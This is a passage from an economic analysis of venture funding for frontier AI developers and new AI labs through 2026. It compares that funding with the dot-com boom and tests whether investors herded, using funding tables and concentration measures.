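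They do not claim that investors spent too little on the internet, and the number of internet companies receiving venture money rose from about 50 a quarter up to mid-1998 to 490 in the first quarter of 2000. Over roughly the same years, the average investment almost quadrupled. In the formula N = K / F, the supply of money (K) grew about fortyfold and the amount each company took (F) grew fourfold, so the number of companies (N) grew tenfold. At the 1996 average investment, the same money would have been enough for nearly 2,000 companies a quarter, if that many had been worth backing. A belief about scale can therefore limit the number of companies even in a boom, while that number is rising.

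But the larger investments may have had other causes. Gompers and Lerner noted that a venture firm with a lot of new money tends to make bigger investments instead of more of them, because its partners can look after only so many companies. Rising valuations also lead to bigger investments if the firm wants to own the same percentage as before. In either case, a firm could invest more in each start-up without believing that start-ups must be large.

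Gompers and Lerner also gave an example that is hard to describe as too little entry. During this boom, investors funded nine competing internet pet-food companies, while fields such as advanced materials and energy technology went without money. The two accounts are compatible if investors crowded into a few visible markets with one strategy and neglected other markets and strategies. On that reading, the many companies of 1999 represented too few different experiments.

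### What happened to the companies

To test their hypothesis, Goldfarb and colleagues used business plans that one venture firm in the north-eastern United States received between 1998 and 2002. Most of the companies never got money from that firm or any other, so the sample isn't limited to the ones investors liked. After removing businesses that didn't depend on the internet and those that never offered anything for sale, they had 788 companies, which they followed to the end of 2004.

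About 53 percent of the companies survived for five years, and 48 percent were still operating in 2004, including those that had been bought. An average of 14 percent closed each year between 2000 and 2004. That is similar to the rate for American television makers in the early 1950s (15 percent) and lower than the rate for car makers during their shakeout of 1910 and 1911 (21 percent). The rate for tyre makers was 30 percent in 1921. Penicillin producers had the lowest rate, at about 6 percent a year.

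If thousands of founders had rushed into hopeless businesses, the closure rate should have been unusually high. Goldfarb and colleagues thought an ordinary rate was a sign that the survivors faced too little competition.

They then compared survival with the amount of outside money that each company had raised.

| Outside money raised | Companies | Still operating in 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 478 | 47% |
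| Up to $1.1 million | 110 | 41% |
| $1.2 to $9.2 million | 121 | 43% |
| $9.4 to $25 million | 39 | 49% |
| More than $25 million | 40 | 67% |

Goldfarb and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between funding and survival after adjusting for when a company started and its type of business. The best-funded companies seem to have done better, but most of them started early, and early companies survived more often regardless of how much they raised. Investors are supposed to choose better companies and then help them, so finding no significant relationship suggests that the large sums did some harm.

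The 138 companies that had raised at least $3 million had taken in $2.92 billion between them. The 86 that had closed or given investors a way to cash out returned minus 44.5 percent a year. If the other 52 had all paid out as much as the successful ones, the whole group would have returned 11 percent, compared with an average of 59 percent for venture investments generally.

### Other explanations for the same facts

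Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledged that the survival rates are their only direct evidence that too few companies entered the market. Nobody has a record of the founders who thought about starting a company and gave up.

A simpler explanation for the survival rates is that a small website costs very little to keep going, whereas a television maker has to pay for a factory. A founder with no outside investors may carry on for years with a business that barely supports her, and 59 percent of the sample had no outside investors. So companies could survive at an ordinary rate even in a crowded market. The closure rate was also highest in the last year of the study, at 19 percent, so the shakeout may not have been over.

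The finding about funding is also weaker than it looks. Only 40 companies raised more than $25 million. After adjustment, their closure rate was 32 percent lower than that of companies without funding, but the margin of error runs from about 64 percent lower to 30 percent higher. Scale may therefore have helped the largest companies considerably. Venture firms also sometimes close a company that its founder would have been content to keep running, which would hide some of the benefit of their money.

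The poor returns are also weak evidence for judging Get Big Fast, since the strategy relies on a few enormous successes to make up for many failures. Goldfarb and colleagues calculated that a single $10 billion success, on the scale of Amazon or eBay, would have brought the whole group up to a normal venture return. A sample of 138 companies could easily miss one. They also cited Robert Hendershott's estimate that a dollar of venture money invested in internet companies between 1995 and 2000 was worth $1.80 at the end of 2001, almost entirely because of a handful of investments made before 1998.

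Later events fit the hypothesis fairly well. If the market had room for more companies, new ones should have appeared once money returned, and they did. Pets.com failed in 2000, but Chewy, founded in 2011, succeeded at selling pet food online. By then, though, far more people had fast connections and were used to buying online, so new companies might have succeeded even if the market had too many in 1999.

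The evidence that investors shared a mistaken belief about scale is stronger than the evidence that the belief left too few companies. The belief appeared throughout the press of the time, and companies without outside money survived about as often as most of those with it. Any estimate of how many more companies would have existed without the belief is close to guesswork.

### Scale, feedback and backers in frontier AI

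Investors still use both histories to interpret AI. The venture capitalist Bill Gurley told Fortune (2026) that he expects a reset because latecomers rush in when they see others getting rich, which is roughly what happened in disk drives. Fortune (2025) reported that Jenny Xiao, an investor who used to work at OpenAI, thought too much money was going into data centres and language-model companies and too little into companies that apply AI. Her view is closer to that of Goldfarb and colleagues.

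In both industries, unlike in frontier AI, a newcomer could start with little money. Engineers leaving IBM could found a disk drive company with an ordinary venture investment, and investors knew it. Internet companies needed even less, but investors had persuaded themselves otherwise. Frontier AI developers spend far more, and more computing does improve a model, so investors have much better reason to believe in scale than they had with online groceries. They may still overestimate its importance, because followers such as MiniMax and Z.ai spend much less than the leaders. That mistake would do more damage in AI than it did in 1999, when an internet founder who couldn't raise $25 million could often carry on without it. An AI developer that can't raise the sum investors consider necessary has no cheap way to stay near the frontier.

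Feedback about product quality, at least, is faster in AI than it was for internet companies, because anyone can try a published model. Disk drive customers could likewise test a drive before ordering thousands, so no investor could believe for long that only large companies made good drives. A strong model from a low-budget developer would similarly show that good models don't have to come from large companies, but someone would have to fund that developer first.

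Evidence about profits has taken longer to arrive, as it did with the internet retailers. The nearest equivalent to the retailers' results for Christmas 1999 is Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, which were much better: the company took in more cash than it spent. These results will probably strengthen the belief that developers must be very large. They are good evidence that scale worked for Anthropic, but they don't show how a developer with a tenth of the money would have done.

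The number of backers that each company needs may matter most. Gompers and Lerner observed that venture firms share fewer of their investments with other firms during booms, so one enthusiastic firm can be enough to launch a company. Many companies can then start easily, as they did in disk drives. A frontier developer usually needs many backers, so if most investors share a belief about the minimum, an investor who disagrees and has $50 million can do little to get one started.

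The crash in Goldfarb and colleagues' model depends on outsiders being unable to tell start-ups apart. Buyers of listed AI shares will know more about each company, since a prospectus describes in detail how it spends its money. But in 1984 investors abandoned computer hardware generally, including companies that had nothing to do with disk drives. If one of the largest AI developers failed and investors reacted the same way, a smaller developer could lose its funding even if it had never tried to match the leader's spending.

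## The largest AI funding rounds, 2023 to 2026

In early 2026 OpenAI raised about $122 billion in a single round, compared with the roughly $1 billion that the internet grocer Webvan spent before it failed. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised most of the money in the largest AI rounds. The table lists their main rounds, in billions of dollars, with valuations that include the new money.

| Date | Company | Sum | Valuation | Lead or largest investors |
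|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | OpenAI | 10 | about 29 | Microsoft |
| May 2023 | Anthropic | 0.45 | about 4 | Spark Capital |
| May 2024 | xAI | 6 | 24 | Several, including Valor and Sequoia |
| October 2024 | OpenAI | 6.6 | 157 | Thrive Capital |
| December 2024 | xAI | 6 | about 50 | Several, including Valor and Sequoia |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | 3.5 | 61.5 | Lightspeed |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | 40 | 300 | SoftBank |
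| Mid-2025 | xAI | 5.3 | not announced | SpaceX |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | 13 | 183 | Iconiq |
| January 2026 | xAI | 20 | about 230 | Several, including Valor and Fidelity |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | 30 | 380 | GIC and Coatue |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | 122 | 852 | Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | 65 | 965 | Google and Amazon each led a part |
| Autumn 2026 | OpenAI | up to 30 | up to 1,280 | Investors from the United Arab Emirates, and Coatue |

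Some of these sums include money that the companies hadn't received when they announced the round. Amazon promised OpenAI $50 billion but was paying $15 billion at first, according to Siegler's *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (2026). The other $35 billion depends on conditions, one of which may be a stock market listing. SoftBank is paying its $30 billion in three instalments. According to PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor Q2 2026* (2026), a survey of American venture capital, investors had already committed $15 billion of Anthropic's $65 billion before the May round. PitchBook and NVCA also warned that the published valuation is usually the highest price anyone paid in a round, so some investors may have paid less.

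The table also leaves out convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Amazon put much of its money into Anthropic this way.

### Stock market listings

xAI stopped raising money independently in the first quarter of 2026, when SpaceX bought it for $250 billion. According to KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q2 2026* (2026), SpaceX's own listing in June raised $75 billion, and $85.7 billion after the banks used their option to sell extra shares.

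Anthropic priced its IPO on 18 November. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, after planning to sell 825 million at $70 to $78 (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). The offering raised $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, the bottom of the $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion range it had reportedly sought a month earlier. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer of the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, told Newsweek that the valuation was "too rich for our tastes".

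OpenAI is raising up to $30 billion privately. It lowered its asking valuation to $1.25 trillion before the new money, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*. In early November it closed the first $11 billion at that valuation, according to Al Bayan's *تمويل بـ11 مليار دولار يرفع قيمة أوبن إيه آي إلى 1.25 تريليون* (2026), which cites Reuters. According to ifeng's *OpenAI拟融资至多300亿美元，投前估值1.25万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC's reporting, OpenAI also filed confidentially for a listing in June, and its finance chief told staff in August that it would be a public company in 2027.

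### How much of all venture money went to these companies

The most widely quoted figure is that OpenAI and Anthropic took 43 percent of the world's venture funding in the first half of 2026. It comes from the database company Crunchbase, whose numbers appear in SiliconANGLE's *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (2026). The figure is correct by Crunchbase's count, since the two companies raised $217 billion in three rounds ($122 billion, $30 billion and $65 billion), or 42.5 percent of its $510 billion total. Other organisations count different totals and so get different shares.

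| Who counted | What they counted | Total ($ billion) | OpenAI and Anthropic ($ billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crunchbase | World, January to June | 510 | 217 | 43% |
| KPMG | World, January to June | 560 | 217 | 39% |
| PitchBook-NVCA | United States, January to June | 413 | 217 | 53% |
| CB Insights | World, January to September | 698 | 227 | 33% |

The CB Insights figures come from Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026).

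The totals differ mainly because the organisations count different things as venture investments. CB Insights' list of the largest European start-up financings in the third quarter of 2026 includes $2.2 billion for Liverpool Football Club. CB Insights also records $10 billion for OpenAI in that quarter, while the largest rounds Crunchbase recorded were two of $5 billion, both raised by other companies. For the third quarter of 2025, Reuters' *AI venture funding continued to surge in third quarter, data shows* (2025) gives Crunchbase's figure of $5.3 billion for xAI, while KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q3 2025* (2025) gives $10 billion. These figures probably differ because xAI raised about half of the larger sum as debt.

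The share also depends on whether promised money is counted. Without Amazon's conditional $35 billion and the $15 billion that investors had committed to Anthropic earlier, the two companies raised $167 billion out of a Crunchbase total of $460 billion, or 36 percent.

The second well-known figure, that five deals took 73 percent of American venture money in the first quarter of 2026, is also correct. PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor Q1 2026* (2026) puts the five at $195.6 billion out of $267.2 billion. GamesBeat's *AI fundings double VC deal value to $267.2B in Q1* (2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, the self-driving car company Waymo ($16 billion) and the data company Databricks ($7 billion). The last two weren't developers of the kind discussed here. The other three took 64 percent of the American total, equal to 52 percent of KPMG's worldwide total for the quarter,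 $332.9 billion.

In the Reuters report on 2025, the figure of 29 percent for Anthropic is its share of the money that went to AI companies in the quarter. Anthropic's $13 billion was 13 percent of the quarter's $97 billion in total venture funding.

Venture funding became more concentrated in 2025, and much more so in the first half of 2026. In the United States, rounds of under $100 million took 43.8 percent of venture money in 2024, 33.1 percent in 2025 and 12.5 percent in the first half of 2026. Worldwide, companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic still received more money than before. KPMG's total for the first half of 2026 was $343 billion without those two companies, while its total for the first half of 2025 was $257 billion with them. In the formula N = K / F, the supply of money (K) rose by more than the amount that went to OpenAI and Anthropic.

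Half-year shares also depend heavily on when a few rounds close. In the third quarter of 2026, by CB Insights' count, OpenAI's $10 billion was about 5 percent of the world total, and Anthropic raised little or nothing. International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) reports, citing Crunchbase, that a record 27 companies raised $1 billion or more in that quarter, up from 14 in the first quarter and 16 in the second. Someone who looked only at the first quarter would conclude that investors were abandoning everyone but the leaders, the opposite of what they would conclude from the third quarter alone.

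### The effective number of developers by money raised

Totals since each company's founding partly avoid this problem. By the end of June, OpenAI had raised $181.9 billion and Anthropic $124.3 billion, according to PitchBook. xAI's rounds in the table add up to about $37 billion. The three companies' shares of the combined total are 53, 36 and 11 percent, which gives an effective number of developers (one divided by the sum of the squared shares) of 2.4.

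This result changes little when the money is counted differently. Anthropic's own accounts imply that it had raised about $140 billion by June, which still gives 2.4. Leaving out Amazon's conditional $35 billion gives 2.5. Adding the second-quarter rounds of three Chinese developers, DeepSeek ($7.4 billion), StepFun ($2.5 billion) and Moonshot AI ($2 billion), also gives 2.5, although it doubles the plain count from three to six. Including the autumn funding, $11 billion for OpenAI and up to $81 billion for Anthropic, brings the number to about 2.3 and may put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI.

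If investors had copied one another's bets on a single company, the number would be much closer to 1. For example, if OpenAI had received Anthropic's money as well as its own, the number would be about 1.2. Investors instead gave the two companies similar amounts, though they could still have been herding into the pair.

### Why venture firms first turned Anthropic down

Venture firms initially dismissed Anthropic as a science project, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and more than 20 refused to invest. Its first money came from people connected with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members regard advanced AI as a serious danger. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led a $124 million round in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led a $580 million round in 2022, a few months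 before FTX collapsed. In May 2023 Spark Capital became the first venture firm to lead a large round in Anthropic, and its partner Yasmin Razavi joined Anthropic's board.

Twenty refusals in a row are only weak evidence of a rejection cascade, because real venture firms refuse nearly everyone. In the cascade model's example, a review of even a bad company is favourable 40 percent of the time, so 20 independent refusals would be almost impossible. But Bernstein describes an investor who holds 50 meetings a year and makes two investments, a rate of 4 percent. At that rate, 20 firms deciding independently would all refuse 44 percent of the time (0.96 to the 20th power). If every firm after the second copied the first two, all 20 would refuse 92 percent of the time, which is only about twice as often.

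We also hear this story only because the company succeeded. Many start-ups close after 20 refusals, and few interviewers ask their founders about it.

Two other explanations fit the refusals at least as well. The firms may have had the same reasonable doubts, which would make this spurious herding. Anthropic had no product, planned research that would cost far more than a normal start-up's, and emphasised safety more than sales. Or the firms may have liked the company but doubted that anyone would fund its later rounds, the financing risk that Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf described. A firm with a few hundred million dollars to invest had good reason to worry about this in 2021.

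A dated list of Anthropic's pitches would help distinguish these explanations. If the firms judged independently, the twentieth should have spent about as long on its review as the first. In a cascade, later firms would have decided faster and done less work, but only if they knew about the earlier refusals, which founders don't usually advertise. The firms' internal memos would be better evidence. In a cascade, some partners would have liked the company but changed their minds because other firms had refused. If partners instead liked the team but doubted that anyone would fund the next billion, the problem was financing risk. If they all doubted that a research lab could make money, the refusals came from a shared opinion.

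OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Anthropic released its own model, Claude, in March 2023, and Spark's round followed two months later. This timing doesn't show whether herding caused the earlier refusals. Public news can break a cascade, but news this big would also have changed the minds of investors who had doubted the company for good reasons.

Whatever caused the refusals, $704 million from outside the usual venture firms kept Anthropic going until investors changed their minds. These early backers cared about AI safety as well as profit, so other firms' doubts about profit were less likely to deter them. Without these backers, Anthropic would probably have disappeared after its 20 refusals, leaving one fewer frontier developer today.

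### Four explanations for the rush that followed

By 2026 investors were competing to invest in the company they had once refused. Herding could explain this, but so could three other things: the companies' revenue was growing very fast, computing costs so much that only huge rounds are useful, and cloud providers and chipmakers were buying shares to keep their customers. Each explanation leads to different predictions.

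| Explanation | Timing | Prices | Who invests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herding | Investors rush in after respected firms commit, even without news | Rise faster than the business does | Firms that refused earlier, and firms with no special knowledge |
| Revenue growth | Rounds follow jumps in sales | Rise about as fast as sales | Anyone who has seen the accounts |
| Cost of computing | Rounds come shortly before large bills | No reason to rise, and a company in urgent need should get a worse price | Whoever has enough money |
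| Securing customers | Investments come with supply contracts | Matter less to the buyer, who earns some of the money back | Cloud providers and chipmakers |

#### Revenue growth

Revenue growth explains the rise in valuations surprisingly well. Anthropic's valuation rose almost 16-fold, from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026, and its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier. On these figures, investors were paying only slightly more per dollar of revenue than before, which leaves little of the increase for herding to explain.

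Valuation and revenue match less closely over shorter periods. The company was valued at $380 billion after the February round, and three months later investors agreed to value it at $900 billion before their new money, about 2.4 times as much. Steady revenue growth of 14 times a year is about 1.9 times a quarter, so revenue explains most of the rise but perhaps not all of it, though sales may have grown faster than average in those months.

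A company that has just grown 14-fold has less room to grow than before, so its price would normally fall relative to sales. Investors who kept paying the same multiple of sales must have expected the growth to continue. Each could have reached that view from the accounts or from the price that others had accepted in the previous round.

Revenue also explains less about valuations in the rest of the field. In the first half of 2026, the median pre-money valuation in Series A rounds was $83 million for American AI companies and $44 million for other companies, according to PitchBook-NVCA. Series A companies have few sales, so investors were mostly paying for expected growth. The gap could reflect a sensible forecast or investors copying each other's bets on AI.

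#### The cost of computing

OpenAI told investors in February that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. A $5 billion round would cover less than 1% of that, so the cost of computing is a good explanation for the size of the rounds.

Computing costs are a worse explanation for the timing of the rounds. By June Anthropic had spent very little of the money it had raised, so it hadn't needed the May round to pay its bills. OpenAI's autumn round began when investors approached the company with a proposal in September, according to CNBC, and people familiar with the deal described it as "opportunistic". These companies seem to raise money when investors offer it on good terms. But suppliers may want to see cash before they sign contracts lasting many years, and OpenAI was negotiating for computing power in the Emirates at the same time, so it is hard to say which bills a round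 was supposed to pay.

Every frontier developer also faces high costs. These costs can explain why only a few companies survive, because a large F means a small N, but not why investors chose these particular companies.

#### Cloud providers and chipmakers

Corporate investors supplied a large part of the money, though the usual statistics overstate their share. Huxiu's *资本即产能* (2026) cites a PitchBook figure that corporate investors account for 87.9 percent of the value of American AI venture deals. KPMG published a similar worldwide series for all industries, with $274.6 billion in the first quarter and $149.1 billion in the second. The KPMG series counts the full value of any round in which a corporate investor takes part, so a chipmaker that puts $10 million into a $1 billion round adds $1 billion to the total.

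Amazon promised $50 billion and Nvidia $30 billion towards OpenAI's $122 billion round, about two-thirds of the total. Nvidia and Microsoft had pledged up to $15 billion, or at most half, of Anthropic's $30 billion round in February. In May, according to Huxiu, Google led a $10 billion part of Anthropic's $65 billion round and Amazon led a $5 billion part, together 23 percent of the round. Cloud providers and chipmakers supplied up to $110 billion of the $217 billion that the two companies raised in the first half of the year.

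Suppliers may pay share prices that other investors wouldn't. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on that chipmaker's products, and the products cost $4 billion to make. The chipmaker gets $6 billion back as profit, so its stake has cost it $4 billion. These figures are invented, and the argument works only if the developer would otherwise have bought less from the chipmaker. But OpenAI would surely have spent much of any other investor's money on the same chips. Amazon's conditions on its $35 billion also suggest that suppliers care about the terms they get.

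This explanation fits OpenAI's March round well but Anthropic's May round much less well, since about $50 billion of the May round came from elsewhere. It does not explain why people bought $81 billion of Anthropic's shares in November.

#### What is left for herding

Investors other than the suppliers and SoftBank provided about $77 billion of the first half's $217 billion, roughly 35 percent, mainly because they expected the shares to rise. Herding is most likely among these investors. PitchBook-NVCA concluded that venture capital had entered "the era of consensus deals" and expected firms with money to spend to crowd into the companies that others also considered the best. Limited partners are concentrating their money too. In the first quarter, five venture firms received 73.1 percent of the new money committed to American funds (separate from the 73.2 percent that went to five deals).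 Gompers and Lerner observed that firms with a lot of new money tend to make bigger investments, so very large funds would end up investing in very large companies even if their managers ignored what other investors were doing.

Prices provide some evidence against the stronger forms of herding. Purely reputational herding would make investors careless about price, but investors in OpenAI's autumn round did care about it, and the company had to ask for less. Anthropic's prospectus provides another test, because until October most people knew the company's finances only from leaks and rumours. If its private investors had been copying one another with very little information, publishing the accounts should have brought the price down. Instead, Anthropic sold more shares than planned, at a higher price, and at a valuation more than 50% above May's. The test is imperfect because everyone who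 bought in November also knew what investors had paid in May.

A better test would use the order in which investors committed money to each round. If financial investors mostly signed up in the days after a famous firm did, rather than after new sales figures came out, herding would be the natural explanation. The companies and their bankers have these records, but funding databases list only each round's closing date.

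Suppliers can copy one another too. Siegler described the big technology companies' stakes as a hedge in case their own AI fails and a way to counter competitors' similar deals. If Amazon invests in OpenAI partly because Microsoft already has, its decision depends on Microsoft's, even though Amazon also wants to sell computing. A supplier can therefore invest both to win customers and to copy rivals, so some of the $110 billion may be herding.

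## New AI labs and how many reach the frontier

While OpenAI and Anthropic were raising very large rounds, investors put money into dozens of new AI labs, many of which had nothing to sell. Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm, counted more than 40 that had together raised about $40 billion. Radical has invested in several of these labs, so it has an interest in making the field look important.

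The rush began in June 2024, when Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, announced Safe Superintelligence. Until then, AI model companies other than the frontier labs had been raising less than $1 billion a quarter combined. According to Radical's figures, the new labs raised roughly $37 billion of their $40 billion in one year.

The table lists ten labs. Mistral is older than the rest and already sells products. Dashes mark missing details.

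| Lab | Founded | Founders came from | Rounds | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2023 | Meta, Google DeepMind | About $3.5 billion, third quarter of 2026 | – |
| Reflection AI | March 2024 | Google DeepMind | About $4.6 billion in all, most recently in March 2026 | $25 billion before the March round |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | OpenAI | $1 billion, September 2024; $2 billion, April 2025; $5 billion, July 2026 | $32 billion (April 2025) |
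| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | OpenAI | $2 billion, July 2025; undisclosed sum from Nvidia, March 2026 | $12 billion (July 2025) |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Late 2025 | Google DeepMind | $1.1 billion seed round | – |
| AMI Labs | Late 2025 | Meta | $1.03 billion, March 2026 | – |
| Flapping Airplanes | Late 2025 | – | $180 million, January 2026; $1 billion, October 2026 | $1.5 billion, then $6 billion |
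| Mirendil | 2026 | Google DeepMind, Anthropic | $200 million, June 2026; $1 billion, November 2026 | About $1 billion, then reportedly $5 billion |
| Discovery Loop | August 2026 | Google | $1.2 billion, December 2026 | – |
| Noeri | 2026 | Stanford University | $110 million, November 2026 | – |

Investors have favourites among the new labs too. Excluding Mistral, the labs in the table have raised about $20 billion. Safe Superintelligence raised two-fifths of that, and the effective number of the nine labs, by money raised, is only 4.4.

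Some of these figures are less certain than they appear. *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says* (Seetharaman, 2026) attributes the $5 billion figure to one person briefed on the deal, and neither company published the terms. Investors may also pay in stages, as Amazon and SoftBank are doing with OpenAI, and companies seldom publish the schedule. *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) announces that Discovery Loop has closed its round but doesn't state when the money will arrive.

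Valuations can also mislead. Dina (2026), in *Baseten valuation could hit $30bn in a $2bn, two-price round*, described a company that sells computing power for running AI models and was offering shares in one round at two prices. If half the money came in at a valuation of $20 billion and half at $30 billion, the headline valuation would be $30 billion, but investors' average price would value the company at $24 billion.

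### Signs of copying

Many of the labs share investors. Nvidia has invested in at least six of the ten, and Huxiu found it on the investor list of almost every new lab. Google or its parent, Alphabet, has invested in at least five. Between 21 October and 2 December 2026, the venture firm Kleiner Perkins took part in three billion-dollar rounds, for Flapping Airplanes, Mirendil and Discovery Loop.

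One firm backing three labs is weaker evidence of herding than it seems, because a firm can spread its bets across the field without looking at anyone else's choices. Nvidia also sells chips to these labs, and a typical new lab spends well over half its money on computing, according to Radical. Herding would involve other investors following Nvidia or Kleiner Perkins into a round, and here too nobody has published the order in which investors signed up.

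The founders also come from a few places. Radical counted more than 40 founders from Google DeepMind, more than from the other three frontier labs it considered combined. *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that all four founders of Discovery Loop came from Google. In the AngelList experiment, only information about the founding team clearly attracted more investors. Investors who judge independently could therefore all choose former DeepMind researchers because they look for the same credentials.

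The research bets vary more than herding would suggest. Radical sorted the labs into six approaches:

- World models, which learn from video and physical interaction to predict what an environment will do next.
- Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own design.
- Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions, usually in a simulator.
- Continual learning, in which a model keeps changing after its training ends.
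- Diffusion, which produces a block of text all at once and then refines it.
- Energy-based models, which score whole solutions against a set of constraints.

During the internet boom, by contrast, investors funded many companies with the same strategy. Some new AI labs still share a strategy. Mirendil and Discovery Loop both want AI agents to do most of the research work, and they announced their billion-dollar funding rounds within two weeks of each other. OpenAI and Anthropic are also trying to automate research, so Mirendil and Discovery Loop have chosen to compete with the richest developers.

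Valuations are the best evidence that investors copy one another. Flapping Airplanes quadrupled its valuation between January and October without a product on sale (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). If the $6 billion valuation includes the $1 billion that investors had just put in, the existing shares rose about 3.3-fold, which is still a large rise for a company whose progress outsiders can't easily measure. Anthropic's valuation grew about as fast as its revenue, but a lab without sales can't be judged that way.

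The timing at Mirendil is more suggestive of herding. Rojas (2026) writes in *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* that reports of talks at a $5 billion valuation appeared in September, three months after investors valued the company at about $1 billion. Mirendil published its main research result on 21 October, so its valuation seems to have risen fivefold before the public saw the best evidence for it. Investors in the talks may have seen the result privately, and in November the company didn't disclose the final valuation.

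Thinking Machines' fundraising is harder to interpret. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported that the company was discussing a valuation of $40 billion or more, over three times its July 2025 valuation. Стаценко (2026), in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*, reported that a third of the team had left, some for Meta. If investors mainly pay for the team, a higher price for a smaller team is odd. But the talks were for $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*. Thinking Machines has agreed to install many Nvidia computers, so Nvidia may be another supplier investing to secure a customer.

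### A sensible reason to fund labs that will probably fail

Investors could fund many labs that will mostly fail without copying one another. Radical described the attraction as a bet that one success could pay for a whole portfolio. As an invented example, suppose investors spend $40 billion on 40 labs, each with a 3 percent chance of becoming another Anthropic. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 70 percent. If early investors still owned a fifth of a lab worth $1.5 trillion, Anthropic's valuation at its listing, their shares would be worth $300 billion. In practice, a successful lab would have to sell many more shares as it grew, so the early investors would end up with much less than a fifth.

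The 3 percent is the weak point because nobody can observe it. Radical noted that venture investors cite OpenAI and Anthropic as proof that a new team can reach the frontier. Those are the two best outcomes, so they are weak evidence about the average one. S&P Global's *Generative AI funding* (2026) used a less selective sample, following up 14 leading start-ups of early 2024, most of them model developers. Nine had stalled and been overtaken by newer companies. Three of the ten best funded had gone bankrupt or lost most of their team or substance. Investors who estimate the odds from the same two successes may all make the same mistake, even if they don't copy one another's investments.

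In early 2025, Palazzolo asked in *How Can Investors Continue Funding AI Developers?* why investors were still funding model makers without products when cheap models from DeepSeek and others were threatening the profits of companies that sold access to theirs. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, suggests in *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* that backers of new labs must expect progress along the current path to level off, leaving time for a different approach. Many of these investors probably have no such theory, but a fund that missed the chance to invest in OpenAI and Anthropic has reason to want a stake in whatever might come next.

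### Counting frontier developers

To compare the number of labs funded with the number at the frontier, we need a rule for which labs are at the frontier. FutureSearch counts a lab as having a frontier model if the model ranks in the top five on a recognised index or, when the lab publishes nothing, if independent experts judge the model to be frontier-class. That works for judging one lab, but a top-five list always has five places, so it can't show whether the number of labs at the frontier is growing.

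A rule based on distance from the frontier avoids this. A developer counts if it has released a model at least as capable as the best one anyone had released as of six months earlier.

At the end of 2023, the leading model was OpenAI's GPT-4, released that March. Google announced Gemini Ultra as its equal in December but didn't release it until February 2024. Anthropic's Claude 2 and the Chinese models were weaker. One developer was therefore at the frontier in 2023, or two if announcing a model is enough.

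In December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google qualify as frontier developers. Meta and SpaceXAI have the computing to compete, but their models are less clearly competitive. The best Chinese developers are some months behind the leaders, so they could fall on either side of a six-month cutoff. The total is therefore fairly certain to be at least three, and perhaps seven at most, if Meta, SpaceXAI and two Chinese companies all qualify.

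A looser rule that allows a one-year gap raises both counts. By the end of 2023, at least six developers had released models about as good as the original ChatGPT: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, xAI and Mistral. In late 2026 the count would probably be eight or more, including several Chinese companies. Under either rule the number has grown, but by far less than the number of funded labs.

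No new AI lab founded since 2024 is known to pass the six-month test. FutureSearch reported that Reflection's first model, Beam 1.0, scored 30 in October on the Artificial Analysis index, where a model needed 54 for fifth place. Thinking Machines' first model, Inkling, ranked thirteenth when it was released in July and scores about 25 on the current scale. Safe Superintelligence has released nothing, so the test can't be applied to it.

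Most of the developers that joined the frontier after 2023 already existed in some form. Anthropic was founded in 2021, and Google and Meta are older. Of the companies founded in 2023, xAI and DeepSeek have probably come closest to the frontier, and each had a rich founder. xAI also raised a great deal from outside investors, but they knew that Elon Musk could keep it running. In Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's terms, both companies had less financing risk than an ordinary start-up.

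FutureSearch has forecast when six of the new labs will first have a frontier model. Its median dates are April 2031 for Safe Superintelligence, October 2031 for Reflection, January 2032 for Thinking Machines, and between 2036 and 2039 for Ineffable, Discovery Loop and AMI Labs. The ranges around these dates are very wide. Safe Superintelligence's runs from November 2027 to July 2039, and for four of the labs the range extends to "never".

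The forecasts are less discouraging taken together. The early end of each range appears to be the date by which FutureSearch gives the lab a one-in-ten chance of reaching the frontier, and for five of the six labs that date falls before September 2029. If the five chances were independent, there would be at least a 41 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that one of these labs reaches the frontier by then. The true chance is probably lower, because a chip shortage or a collapse in funding would hurt all the labs at once. FutureSearch expects OpenAI or Anthropic to build superintelligence before any of these labs matters.

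### Why most new labs stop short

The most obvious obstacle is the cost of computing. The $40 billion that Radical counted across all the new labs would last about a year at the rate Anthropic was spending in the third quarter of 2026. If F in the formula N = K / F is what Anthropic spends in a year, the $40 billion could support one developer.

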